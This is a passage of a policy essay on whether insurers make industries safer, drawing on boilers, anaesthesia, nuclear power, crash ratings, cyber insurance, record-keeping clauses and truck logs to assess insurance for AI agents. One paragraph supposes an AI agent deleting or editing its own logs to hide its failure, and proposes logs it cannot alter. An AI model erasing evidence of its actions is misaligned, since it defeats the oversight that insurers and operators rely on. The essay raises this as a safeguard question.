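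The nuclear programme's fees also did little to encourage safety. As Trout explains, the government calculated each fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount, so an operator could lower its fee only by designing a smaller plant, not by improving maintenance or staff training. An AI programme would have the same weakness if it based its fees only on the size of a training run. To reward care, it would have to charge less for a run with stronger safeguards, which requires a risk estimate that neither insurers nor governments can yet make with much confidence.

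## When have insurers' requirements made an industry safer?

The American government's nuclear fees did little for safety because they depended only on the size of a plant. Private insurers can do more, such as inspecting their customers, charging careful ones less, requiring precautions and refusing to renew a policy. Some scholars therefore think insurers can regulate an industry better than a government can. Others think insurers mostly undo part of the damage that insurance does by making people careless.

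### Why an insurer might regulate well

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) makes the best-known case for insurers as private regulators. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers know more about risk than government agencies and courts do, and have a stronger reason to use what they know. An insurer that has already collected the premium keeps every dollar of loss it prevents, while a government inspector earns the same salary whether or not a factory burns down. Competition gives insurers another reason to reduce risk, because an insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and take customers from its rivals.

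The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a shorter version by the same two law professors, describes how pollution insurers send engineers to landfills to see how the operator disposes of waste. It also reports that car insurers often give a 20% discount to owners who fit Lojack, a transmitter that helps to recover stolen cars. Lojack also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars. Owners have little reason to pay for that benefit to strangers, but an insurer does, because it covers many of those strangers.

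Insurance can also improve the incentives of a judgment-proof firm. Suppose a chemical firm worth $4 million has a 3% chance each year of an accident that would cost its neighbours $10 million. A safety system costing $150,000 a year would cut that chance to 1%, preventing $200,000 of expected harm a year. But the firm can lose only the $4 million it owns, so the system would reduce its own expected losses by just $80,000 a year, and it doesn't buy the system. Now suppose the firm has a $10 million policy. Ignoring the insurer's other costs, the annual premium is $300,000 without the system and $100,000 with it. The system now saves the firm $200,000 a year in premiums, which is $50,000 more than it costs, so the firm installs it and the chance of an accident falls to 1%.

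This works only if the insurer can tell whether the system is running. Otherwise the insurer has to charge the same price either way, and the insured firm has no financial reason to install the system. The firm would also rather not buy the policy, because it expects to lose $120,000 a year without insurance, while the policy and the system together cost $250,000.

### Why sceptics doubt it

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) defines success as a "net regulatory effect", meaning that an industry causes less harm with insurance than without it. If being insured makes companies more careless and the insurer undoes only half of that effect, the insurer has not succeeded by this definition. Trout works for AIUC, which would probably benefit from the compulsory insurance the paper recommends, although AIUC did not fund the research. The paper is still useful because it collects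 failures as well as successes, mostly from other scholars' studies.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, law professors and the leading sceptics, accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm but think enthusiasts expect far too much of them. They point out that a deductible is just the part of a loss left uninsured, so insurance deserves little credit for any care the deductible encourages. Trout replies that even a small deductible can affect behaviour out of proportion to its size.

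Abraham and Schwarcz's stronger argument is that competition can discourage insurers from researching how to prevent losses. Suppose an insurer spends $1 million working out how to prevent warehouse fires and teaches its customers how to do it. A rival can then offer those customers a lower premium, because they are now safer and the rival has no research to pay for.

Liability insurers can also save money without making anyone safer. They pay for successful claims, so they benefit if their customers become harder to sue. Trout cites research which found that insurers covering employers against employees' lawsuits mostly coached them to avoid being sued instead of helping them create a healthy workplace. Destroying records of negligence would also lower liability without preventing accidents. An insurer that gives serious safety advice may be sued over it.

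### Boilers and electrical goods

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, is an early example of an insurer that tried to prevent accidents. Steam boilers in factories and ships often exploded, and the company sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors looked for corrosion, cracked plates and faulty safety valves, and an owner who refused to make repairs could lose coverage. The insurer could check the boilers easily and had good reason to, because it paid for the explosions.

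The number of explosions this prevented is hard to estimate. Boilers did become safer, but over the same decades manufacturers began using better steel, engineers agreed on a national boiler code, states passed inspection laws, and electric motors replaced many steam engines. Comparing insured with uninsured boilers wouldn't settle the question either, because the insurer could turn away the most dangerous ones.

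Insurers created Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. It tests products against published standards and lets manufacturers label those that pass, so an insurer can ask for labelled lamps instead of examining every lamp in a shop. Insurers can also share the cost of a common laboratory, so no single insurer has to pay for research that its rivals could copy. Trout and colleagues present Underwriters Laboratories as a model for AI, but unlike AIUC, it did not sell insurance on the products it approved.

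According to the Cato Institute article, insurers developed many of the standards for fire prevention and building codes, which builders, firefighters, courts and lawmakers later accepted. Insurers' contribution to any fall in the number of fires is less certain, because local governments made the codes compulsory and manufacturers had their own reasons to make safer products.

### Anaesthesia

In the early 1980s, anaesthetists made up 3% of the faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12% of malpractice payouts, according to *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020). Harvard insured itself against malpractice claims. *From the Literature* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) reports that the anaesthesia department set up a committee after Harvard's insurance body asked whether major accidents were preventable.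 The committee, chaired by Eichhorn, produced monitoring standards in 1985. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted similar standards for the whole country in 1986.

The ASA standards set simple requirements. A qualified person had to stay in the room throughout the operation, which some anaesthetists had not been doing. Staff had to use an oxygen analyser, an alarm that sounded if a ventilator became disconnected, and a continuous heart trace, and to check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. The standards at first only encouraged two newer devices, the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. Pulse oximetry became part of the standard in 1989.

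Claims soon became much less serious. Pierce reports in *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* that a state-wide insurance association in Massachusetts had 27 major claims involving a lack of oxygen in the 18 months to the end of 1986 and none in 1988. In a national study from the 1970s, anaesthesia made up about 3.5% of malpractice claims but 11% of their cost. At one large insurer in the late 1980s, it was still 3.5% of claims but only 3.6% of the cost. Patients still made claims, but for much less severe injuries, as one would expect if staff were noticing problems earlier.

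Premiums also fell. Eichhorn says Harvard's anaesthetists paid 66% less in 1991 than in 1986. Some of that drop could reflect a change in malpractice premiums for all doctors. Pierce gives a better measure, the factor by which an insurer multiplies its lowest premium, usually the one for family doctors who do no surgery. For anaesthetists, this factor fell from 5.0 to 3.0 at Harvard's insurer and from 5.0 to 3.5 at two others.

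It is harder to show that the standards caused the improvement. Eichhorn reviewed about a million cases from 1976 to 1988 at Harvard's hospitals and judged that better monitoring would have prevented most of the serious accidents, including those responsible for 88% of the payouts. He had helped to write the standards and knew how each case had ended, which could have biased his judgement. The review found only 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia, one of them after the standards took effect, and the fall was not statistically significant. At the average rate for the whole period, 280,000 operations would lead to about three such accidents on average, and to one or none about 19% of the time by chance. A randomised trial of 20,802 patients by Moller and colleagues also failed to show that pulse oximetry improved patients' outcomes after surgery.

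There are several rival explanations. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* lists earlier research on anaesthetic mishaps, better devices, a new patient safety foundation and a 1982 television documentary, which warned that 6,000 patients would die or suffer brain damage. Dr Cheney, a speaker quoted in APSF's *ASA Panel Examines Improved Anesthesia Mortality/Morbidity*, credited the publicity around the standards more than the standards themselves. Pierce believed the standards and devices were responsible to a considerable extent, but acknowledged better training and better-qualified doctors might also have helped.

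Liability law probably mattered too. The ASA deliberately called its rules "standards of care" instead of guidelines. Eichhorn explains that an anaesthetist who wilfully ignored them and injured a patient would certainly lose a malpractice case. Much of the pressure to comply came from the fear of a lawsuit, so insurers did not have to enforce the rules themselves.

Trout and colleagues credit the Closed Claims Project, in which anaesthetists study insurers' files on finished malpractice cases, with turning pooled claims data into best practices that helped to reduce deaths sharply. The project is a good example of insurers sharing data, but it began only in the mid-1980s, at about the same time as Harvard's standards, and needed time to collect cases. Harvard's insurer had already lowered the anaesthetists' factor from 5.0 to 4.0 by September 1987, according to Pierce's *Good News and Bad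 News on Safety* (1987). The project can't have caused much of that first improvement, although its findings may have contributed to later ones.

*Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a review in which anaesthesia-related deaths fell from one in 10,000 procedures to one in 200,000 after safety measures were introduced, but the review gave no evidence that the drop was statistically significant.

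Insurers therefore deserve some of the credit. Their payout figures showed the problem, and one insurer's questions led doctors to address it. But doctors wrote the rules, and the premium cuts mostly rewarded an improvement that had already happened. By 1990 the ASA was telling members that following the standards might lower their premiums, which gave any holdouts another reason to comply.

### Nuclear inspections after Three Mile Island

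After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the owners of other American reactors realised that one careless operator could turn the public against all of them. Trout recounts how the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other nuclear operators pressed the two companies to settle, and they did.

The industry also created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police its members. INPO inspects and grades plants, collects good practices and recommends improvements. The owners' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), uses INPO's inspections in underwriting and setting premiums. NEIL insures only INPO members, so an operator that left INPO would lose its NEIL cover.

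American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. Nuclear insurers had early on estimated one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, which would have meant about ten over that period. The gap is large enough to suggest that reactors became considerably safer, even though it isn't clear exactly which accidents the estimate included.

It is unclear how much of the improvement was due to NEIL. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but also on the government's power to intervene. It once got a plant owner's top executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke an operator's licence. Trout notes that some scholars consider the threat of stricter regulation crucial to sustaining this system. The commission also tightened its rules after 1979, so reactors might have become much safer even if NEIL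 had charged every operator the same premium.

Sceptics can also point out that Three Mile Island already had liability insurance from a specialist, American Nuclear Insurers, which had its own engineers and inspectors. American Nuclear Insurers is owned by investors, while NEIL is a mutual, and Trout takes this contrast as evidence that mutuals are better at getting competitors to cooperate. That may be right, but the accident itself may have mattered more than the type of insurer. Operators had been liable for part of the cost of one another's disasters since 1975, but they created an effective system for policing one another only after the accident.

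### Crash ratings

American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect occupants. The institute has no power over manufacturers and sets no conditions for drivers. It relies on car buyers caring about safety and on manufacturers wanting a good rating to advertise. As with Underwriters Laboratories, insurers share the cost, so no single company pays for research that its rivals can use for free.

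Manufacturers have redesigned cars to do better in the institute's tests, which is good evidence that the ratings affect car design. But the federal government has published its own crash ratings since the late 1970s, before the institute began its present series in 1995, and seat-belt laws, campaigns against drunk driving and better roads also reduced deaths. Trout notes that insurers lobbied for a law making airbags compulsory in new cars. Their lobbying may have saved many lives, but it did so by persuading the government to regulate.

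Car insurance can also make drivers less careful. Trout cites a 2004 study of traffic deaths by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, which found strong evidence that drivers take more risks as insurance becomes more widespread. He also cites a more encouraging 2021 study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer once the monitoring started. Insurers can use crash tests to assess a car's design, but they have to observe the driving to reward careful drivers.

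### Multi-factor authentication

Cyber insurers ask about multi-factor authentication (MFA), a second login step, such as a code from a phone, that can stop a criminal who has stolen an employee's password. They began to take it much more seriously after a wave of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money to release them. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers did not anticipate the sharp rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums. Many insurers also require MFA, encryption and firewalls.

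Far more companies now use MFA, and insurers may well have contributed, since a company facing a much higher premium or no cover has a good reason to install it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says that MFA became normal because of insurers' caution in the 2010s. That seems to give insurers too much credit, as they only began checking customers' answers independently after the ransomware losses. Software companies were also making MFA easier to use, some regulators required it, and the attacks themselves had frightened many firms.

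Installing MFA also does not guarantee that it will prevent attacks. According to Proeve, many applicants who claimed to use it had set it up badly. A firm might protect its employees' email but forget an old administrator account, which a criminal could then use to get in. Some insurers have since gone to court over false answers about security.

Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers often lack good evidence, even in their own claims files, about which security measures work best. One reason is that insurers commonly supply a lawyer to oversee the investigation of an attack, and the lawyer may not want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, because the customer's opponents could use that record in court. Without such records, it is harder for insurers to learn how to prevent future attacks.

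Premiums give companies little reason to spend more on security either. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers base premiums mostly on revenue and industry because their long questionnaires miss important technical details. Better assessments exist, but brokers and customers dislike intrusive ones, and an insurer that insists on them could lose business.

An insurer's claims can also fall without companies in general becoming safer. Suppose that 600 firms use MFA properly and face a 2% chance of a serious attack each year, while another 400 do not and face a 6% chance. An insurer that covers all of them expects 36 claims. If it refuses the 400, it expects only 12 claims, but the expected number of attacks across all 1,000 firms is still 36. If half of the 400 then install MFA to get cover, that number falls to 28 if they all set it up properly, or to 32 if only half of them do. The insurer's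 loss ratio could look excellent in all of these cases.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurers were largely ineffective at reducing their customers' overall exposure to attacks. After more than two decades of cyber insurance, there is little evidence that it has made companies more secure. Multi-factor authentication may still be useful, and some insurers may have persuaded customers to install it. But criminals change their methods, so a precaution can work well against stolen passwords while total losses continue to rise.

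### What the successes have in common

The more successful cases share some conditions, although none meets every condition perfectly. The table compares these cases with cyber insurance and with insurance for businesses that deploy AI agents.

| Case | Can somebody check the precaution? | What kind of insurer? | Does the insurer pay when it fails? | Can customers do without cover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
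| Boilers | Yes, by inspection | A specialist | Yes | Often |
| Electrical goods | Yes, by testing the product | Competitors with a shared laboratory | Yes, if there is a fire | Not if a lender requires it |
| Anaesthesia | Yes, from the equipment and staff present | Harvard's own insurer, and others elsewhere | Yes | Rarely, because hospitals usually require it |
| Nuclear power | Partly, by expert inspection | A mutual and a specialist | Yes, up to the limit | No |
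| Car design | Yes, by crash testing | Competitors with a shared institute | Yes | No, in nearly every state |
| MFA | Partly, because faulty settings are easy to miss | Mostly competitors | Yes | Often |
| AI agents | Partly | Competitors, including specialists | Less and less | Usually |

A few famous cases can't prove which conditions matter most, especially as people tend to remember the successes. Other research gives the pattern some support. Trout finds that nearly all the most prominent successes involve mutuals, and that even sceptics accept that specialist insurers can be good at reducing losses. A monopoly insurer also keeps more of the benefit from its safety research, and Trout cites a study of Swiss building insurance in which monopoly insurers spent more on prevention.

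AI agents partly meet the condition that insurers can check a precaution. If a retailer says that its refund agent needs a person's approval for any refund above $1,000, a tester can ask the agent for $1,500 and see whether it waits for approval. Other safeguards are much harder to judge. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on how to make AI systems safer beyond broad ideas such as audits, testing and transparency. A software update can also change an agent overnight, whereas a boiler's safety valve stayed the same between inspections.

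The market for AI insurance is split among competing firms. Armilla, Munich Re, Testudo and AIUC are specialists or have specialist teams, which should help them improve safety, but if one of them paid to discover which safeguards prevent claims, the others could copy those safeguards. A mutual insurer might suit the few leading model developers. Deployers are far more numerous and varied, so a shared testing body like Underwriters Laboratories seems more realistic for them.

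Insurers are also trying to avoid paying for many AI losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes them as "regulating by withdrawal", because they exclude AI instead of setting standards for it. An insurer that excludes a loss saves nothing when a customer prevents it. Under silent coverage, the insurer may have to pay, but it can't reward customers for reducing a risk it hasn't asked about.

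Even insurers that cover AI agents may not find prevention worthwhile for smaller customers. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate amount of attention, and the specialist AI policies now on sale have much lower limits. In the studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews, insurance appeared to reduce catastrophic spills and leaks, but for frequent, minor pollution it helped a little at best and sometimes made firms less careful. Most mistaken refunds resemble minor pollution, and paying for them out of premiums costs an insurer less than sending an engineer to every shop.

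Finally, most businesses can use AI agents without insuring them. If an insurer demands expensive safeguards, such a business can decline the cover and keep using the agent. Businesses have continued to adopt agents while AI exclusions have spread, which suggests that many accept the risk or haven't noticed it. CSIS argues that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited, which may be true where a lender or a large client insists on cover.

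The leading developers would have no such choice under the compulsory catastrophe insurance that Trout proposes. They could then meet most of the conditions, because developers are few, their potential losses are enormous, and their insurer could afford engineers to inspect them. Deployers meet fewer of the conditions. A bank whose agents move large sums might get the kind of attention nuclear insurers give a reactor, but a small retailer is more likely to get a questionnaire and an exclusion.

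## Have insurers required record-keeping before?

Insurers have required records before, mostly to check what a policyholder had lost. But most of the requirements that made boilers, operating theatres and reactors safer were controls, meaning precautions that make a loss less likely or less costly. For example, a safety valve can stop a boiler from exploding, while a log of the boiler's pressure can usually only show afterwards whether the operator ignored a warning.

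A business that uses an AI agent can have both controls and records. If a retailer has staff approve every refund above $1,000, the approval is a control because it can stop a bad refund. The trace showing who approved the refund and what information they had is a record. It can help settle the claim, though it doesn't bring the money back. A record can also prevent losses if somebody reads it in time, or if people take more care because they know it exists.

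The effect of a record also depends on who demands it. An insurer can refuse to pay a customer who kept no record, but it can't demand one from a business that goes without insurance. A government can demand records from a whole industry.

### The iron-safe clause

When a shop burned down in nineteenth-century America, the owner was often the only person who knew how much stock had been inside. Many fire insurers therefore used an iron-safe clause, which required the merchant to keep books of all purchases and sales, take a regular inventory, and lock both in a fireproof safe whenever the shop was closed. Later versions also let the merchant keep them in any secure place that a fire in the shop would not reach. A merchant who couldn't produce the books after a fire lost coverage.

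The books let the insurer estimate the value of goods destroyed in a fire. Suppose a merchant's last inventory came to $10,000, and he had since bought $3,000 of goods and sold goods that had cost him $5,000. His stock at the time of the fire was worth about $8,000, so a claim for $13,000 would be suspicious.

In the Kentucky case *Fidelity-Phoenix Fire Insurance Co. v. Hyden*, three dissenting judges argued that the clause was an insurer's only practical protection against fraud over the value of the stock. A merchant could fill his shelves with empty boxes to make his shop look full. The clause may also have made arson less tempting, because a merchant with honest books could not claim for more than he had. But it did nothing to prevent accidental fires, since the safe protected only the books.

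### How strictly courts enforced it

Insurance law had traditionally been harsh on policyholders who broke such promises. In an English case of the 1780s, a ship's owner had warranted that it left Liverpool with at least fifty hands. The ship left with 46 and took on six more a few hours later. An enemy captured it the following March, when the earlier shortage could have made no difference, but the insurer still recovered the money it had paid.

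In *Western Assur. Co. v. Redding* (1895), the Fifth Circuit, an American appeals court, discussed the Liverpool case but declined to treat a shopkeeper the same way. Joseph Redding kept a small country store in Florida and had $1,000 of insurance on his stock. After a fire he produced all his books except one, a list of the last three weeks of cash sales, which had burned on the desk where he left it. The insurer believed that the fire was arson and that Redding had reason to expect it, and it refused to pay. It also complained that his books were too crude to show what he had in stock.

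Two of the three judges sided with Redding. They accepted that a statement about the facts at the start of a policy must be exactly true, but thought courts should be more reluctant to take away cover when a policyholder breaks a promise to keep doing something during the policy. They also thought the insurer's agent must have known that a country shopkeeper would not keep sophisticated accounts, and wrote that "the very imperfections of these books vouch their good faith". The third judge would have enforced the clause literally because both parties had agreed to it.

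The majority's view looks sensible because the missing record could hardly have changed the claim. Redding's cash sales had been running at about $25 a month, so the burned book probably covered less than $30 of sales. He had counted his stock at about $4,900 two weeks before the fire.

In *Liverpool & London & Globe Insurance v. Kearney* (1901), the U.S. Supreme Court adopted a similar approach for the federal courts. A fire that began in a livery stable spread towards a hardware shop in what is now Oklahoma. As the shop's windows cracked in the heat, one of the owners opened the safe and carried the books home, but he lost the inventory in the confusion. The insurer argued that he had broken the clause twice, by taking the papers out of the safe and by failing to produce the inventory.

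The Court rejected both arguments. It held that the books only had to show purchases and sales fairly to a person of ordinary intelligence. The owners would lose their cover if they withheld the records or lost them deliberately or through negligence, but not if they lost them while acting in good faith and with the care of a prudent person. The Court added that the insurer might have had a better case if the owners had left the papers in the safe expecting it to fail.

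Other courts found different ways to avoid harsh results. Some held that an insurer had given up the right to rely on the clause if its agent sold the policy knowing that the merchant had no safe. Kentucky's highest court went further and refused to enforce the clause, reasoning that the merchant had received nothing in return for the promise. The dissenters in *Hyden* called this an error that no other state shared. They said courts elsewhere upheld the clause but required only substantial compliance, which means achieving the requirement's purpose despite minor lapses.

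Merchants could still lose. An opinion by the federal judge Sibley concerns a merchant who had bought out his partner in 1937. The trial court rejected his claim because his books and inventories did not satisfy the clause, and he appealed. Court reports contain only disputed claims, so they can't show how much fraud the clause prevented or how many honest merchants gave up without suing. But they show that insurers could make record-keeping a condition of cover and that courts would usually enforce it, though they seldom required exact compliance.

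### Records conditions in jewellers' and crime policies

Jewellers' policies still contain similar conditions, and for much the same reason. A jeweller's stock is small, valuable and easy to hide, and after a burglary the insurer has to rely on the jeweller's account of what was in the safe. On its application form, Acadia Insurance (2017) asks whether the applicant keeps a detailed and itemised inventory, a record of purchases and sales, and records of other people's property. It also asks how often the applicant counts the stock.

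Many jewellers have both a question about records on a form and a record-keeping condition in the policy, which is stronger. In New York, courts have treated the record-keeping requirement as a condition precedent, a duty the policyholder must fulfil before the insurer has to pay. Freeman (2013), in *Record-Keeping Was a Condition Precedent to Insurance Coverage*, reports a case in which an appeal court found such a condition clear. In an earlier case, the New York Appellate Division let an insurer reject a claim because the business had not substantially complied with a duty to keep a detailed inventory, including a separate list of the stock its travelling sales staff carried.

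Courts may also divide a claim according to the quality of the records. In 2008 the New York Appellate Division held that an insured jeweller had failed to show he met the records condition for most of his loss. But it let him go to trial over goods that another jeweller had left with him to sell, because he might have kept proper records of those. This seems fairer than cancelling all the cover for one gap, and a business still benefits somewhat from keeping partial records.

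A record-keeping condition can apply to property that nobody would normally record. The Georgia case *Kaplan v. Fireman's Fund Insurance* concerned a merchant who kept a personal ring in his business safe. He argued that personal belongings have no place in a shop's books. The court replied that the policy required records of "all the insured property", so he needed a record of the ring if he wanted the insurer to pay for it. A company could make the same mistake with AI agents if it logged its official customer-service agent but not an agent that one employee had set up.

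Insurers do not always use a breach to refuse the whole claim. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial firms, describes a jeweller who claimed for a stolen ring. The insurer offered £25,000, based on the ring's value when a supplier first lent it to the shop, because the jeweller had no invoice showing it had later bought the ring. When the jeweller complained that the ring was now worth far more, the insurer also pointed to a condition precedent requiring detailed stock records.

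A burglary can remove the records needed to measure the loss. One policy discussed in *Hyden* covered a loss only if the insurer could determine it accurately from the policyholder's books, but the thieves had taken the books along with the contents of the safe. The Kentucky courts did not let the insurer rely on the condition. AI insurers would face a similar problem if an agent had permission to edit or delete its logs, because it could destroy the evidence of its own failure. Storing the logs where the agent can't change them would protect them, much as a fireproof safe protects books from fire.

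Some devices both control risk and keep records. Insurance Business' *Lloyd's not obligated to cover diamond loss* describes a policy that required alarms and security cameras to work at all times. The cameras were not working when a diamond disappeared, and a New York appeal court agreed that Lloyd's did not have to pay. A visible camera might have deterred a thief, and its recording might have shown what happened, but the policyholder lost the cover without anyone having to establish which of these would have mattered.

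### Drivers who let their insurer watch

Motor insurers can now record how their customers drive. Many American insurers offer a discount to drivers who share data from a phone app or a connected car. According to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*, the discount can be as much as 30% or 40%, or nothing if the insurer decides the driver is high-risk. "Black box" policies are stricter and require a recording device in the car. In Britain, where young drivers often buy these policies, the insurer can typically cancel the cover if the driver removes or disables the box.

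In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2019) studied a voluntary monitoring programme at a large American insurer and found that drivers became 30% safer when the insurer monitored them. New customers could plug a device into their car for up to six months. The insurer used the data to adjust their later premiums and did not share it with other companies. Customers who declined could still buy a policy, and the insurer did not raise their prices when it introduced the programme.

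Jin and Vasserman had data on more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016, and on the prices rival insurers would have charged them. They compared drivers' claims during the monitored period with their claims afterwards, and used unmonitored drivers to account for other changes over time. They counted only liability claims, which drivers can't easily hide because another party is involved.

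Better driving under monitoring explained only 64% of the difference in risk between monitored and unmonitored drivers in the first six months. If 1,000 unmonitored drivers made 50 claims in that time, which is close to the average in the data, then at the study's proportions 1,000 volunteers would have made about 43 claims without the device and about 30 with it. Of the 20 fewer claims, 13 would be due to more careful driving and 7 to safer drivers being more likely to enrol.

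An insurer therefore learns something from a driver's decision to enrol, before it sees any data. It also learns from the data, since drivers' monitoring scores still predicted their claims after the device was removed. So monitoring helps with adverse selection as well as moral hazard.

The main difficulty was getting people to take part. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver disliked monitoring as much as paying $93, because of the loss of privacy, the effort or the trouble of deciding. Safer drivers disliked it less. In a later version, Jin and Vasserman (2021) say the insurer had to offer large discounts to get people to enrol. They still find an overall gain to customers and the insurer together of about $13 per driver a year, or 1.7% of the premium, mostly from safer driving.

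Compulsory monitoring might not make every driver 30% safer, because that figure comes from volunteers who knew that careful driving could earn them a discount. Reckless drivers might improve more because they have more room to improve, or less because they don't care about the discount. Insurers would also lose what they learn from seeing who chooses to enrol.

Compulsory monitoring could easily cost unwilling drivers more than it saves in claims. The average driver in the study paid $380 for six months of liability cover. If claims cost the insurer 60% of that, cutting them by 30% would save about $68, less than the $93 the average driver would pay to avoid being monitored. This rough calculation leaves out harm that the policy doesn't cover and the value of better prices later, but it suggests why an insurer might prefer to offer a discount for monitoring. If the insurer made monitoring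 compulsory, drivers who hated it could buy from a rival.

Customers switch less readily than that might suggest. The average driver in the study gave up $284 a year by not moving to a cheaper insurer. An insurer could therefore probably impose a mildly unpopular condition on existing customers without losing most of them. It would have more trouble attracting new customers, who are already comparing offers.

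Jin and Vasserman also used their economic model to estimate the effect of a law forcing the insurer to share its monitoring data with competitors. The insurer would offer smaller rewards for enrolling, because its rivals could use the data without paying for it. Fewer drivers would then enroll, leaving both customers and the insurer worse off. This is a prediction, not an observed result, but it is a reason for caution about proposals to pool AI insurers' data. Pooling claims data could help insurers learn which tests work, but if they also had to share detailed logs, each would have less reason to pay customers for those logs.

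### Recorders that governments require

Governments have made several kinds of recorder compulsory, or set rules for what they must store.

| Recorder | What it stores | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Flight recorders | Flight data, such as speed and altitude, and sound from the cockpit | National aviation authorities, following international standards |
| Ship voyage data recorders | Position, speed, radar images and speech on the bridge | Governments, under an international treaty on safety at sea |
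| Vehicle event data recorders | Speed, braking and other data from the seconds around a crash | The EU requires them in new cars; the United States regulates the data if a manufacturer fits one |
| Data storage systems for automated driving | When the system took control, asked the driver to take over, or gave control back | UN Regulation No. 157, for cars with automated lane keeping |
| Electronic truck logs | When the truck moved and how long the driver worked | The American truck safety regulator, and the EU with a similar device |

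Most of these devices exist because investigators needed to know what had happened. By the late 1990s, the US National Transportation Safety Board had recommended voyage recorders for more than twenty years, according to one of its documents, because it wanted them for reconstructing accidents. Data from a flight recorder may lead engineers, after a crash, to fix a fault in hundreds of other aircraft.

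The storage system for automated driving is the closest of these to an AI agent's activity log. After a crash, insurers need to know whether the person or the software was driving, because that may decide who is liable. The system records handovers between the two, but it doesn't fully explain why the software acted as it did. A similarly small record for an AI agent might show which actions a person approved, which would settle some disputes but not explain a bad decision.

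Regulators have often been reluctant to make recorders compulsory. In the late 1990s the American car safety regulator, NHTSA, refused a petition to require crash data from airbag sensors, partly because manufacturers were already moving towards collecting it. When NHTSA later wrote a rule for event data recorders, Automotive Fleet reported that car makers complained it was vague and expensive, while safety campaigners thought it was too weak.

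### Insurers' campaign for electronic truck logs

American motor insurers openly campaigned for one of these records for almost thirty years. Federal rules limit how long truck drivers may work, and since 1938 drivers had written their hours in paper logbooks. The logbooks were so easy to falsify that drivers called them "comic books", according to a 2016 *Status Report* from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurers' crash-testing body.

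In October 1986, IIHS petitioned the government to require automatic recorders, and the government refused two months later. FHWA's *Electronic Recorder Study*, a brief from the highway agency, says the government instead began work on a rule to let companies use recorders voluntarily. By 2014, IIHS had submitted five petitions and more than twenty comments, as McCartt (2014), its head of research, told the regulator. When the government proposed to require only the worst offenders to use recorders, IIHS told senators the rule would be "a travesty".

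Recorders also had support outside the insurance industry. The accident investigator had recommended tamper-proof recorders in 1990, and the main association of trucking companies dropped its opposition and made the devices a priority in 2010. Many large companies already used them, and a universal rule would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by breaking the limits on working hours. Insurers probably had a similar reason to lobby the government instead of requiring recorders in their own policies. An insurer that demanded recorders on its own could lose customers to one that didn't, but no trucking company could avoid a federal rule by changing insurer.

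Independent drivers objected, and in 2011 a federal court struck down the limited rule because companies might use the recorders to pressure tired drivers to keep driving. The regulator, FMCSA, added protection against such harassment in *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), the rule that finally required the devices. It took effect in December 2017 for most of the roughly three million drivers who had kept paper logs. The government expected it to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, and to save the industry over $1 billion a year, mainly on paperwork.

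The record did make drivers follow the hours limits more often. The share of roadside inspections that found a violation of those limits fell from 6% before the mandate to 3.8% under light enforcement and 2.5% under strict enforcement, according to Supply Chain Dive.

Crashes did not fall in the same way. *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) examined four million inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. It compared small companies, most of which installed the devices because of the mandate, with eight large ones that had used them for years. The University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* summarises the results. Companies with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following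 too closely. Crashes at small companies did not fall and may have risen. Heavy Duty Trucking reports a 9% increase for companies with two to twenty trucks.

The likely explanation is that drivers hurried. Suppose a 660-mile trip takes twelve hours at an average of 55 miles per hour, and the law allows eleven hours of driving. With a paper log, a driver could take twelve hours and write down eleven. With an electronic log, the driver has to average 60 miles per hour or stop short of the destination. Many drivers earn more when they cover more miles, so they have a reason to speed.

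Elking (2022) also found that the mandate did not reduce deaths on the road. But neither study could easily have detected the benefit the government had predicted. Large truck crashes killed 2,485 people in passenger vehicles in 2014, so saving 26 lives would be an improvement of about 1%. Scott and colleagues' data also ended less than nine months after the mandate began, and the eight large companies may have differed from small ones in other ways. The rise in unsafe driving is better evidence of a problem than the change in crashes, because it fits the pressure the devices put on drivers.

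The same thing could happen with AI agents. If an insurer checks only whether the log shows that a person approved every refund above $1,000, busy staff may approve refunds without reading them, and the log will still pass. A useful log would also have to show how long the person took and what information was on the screen.

### Logging in cyber insurance

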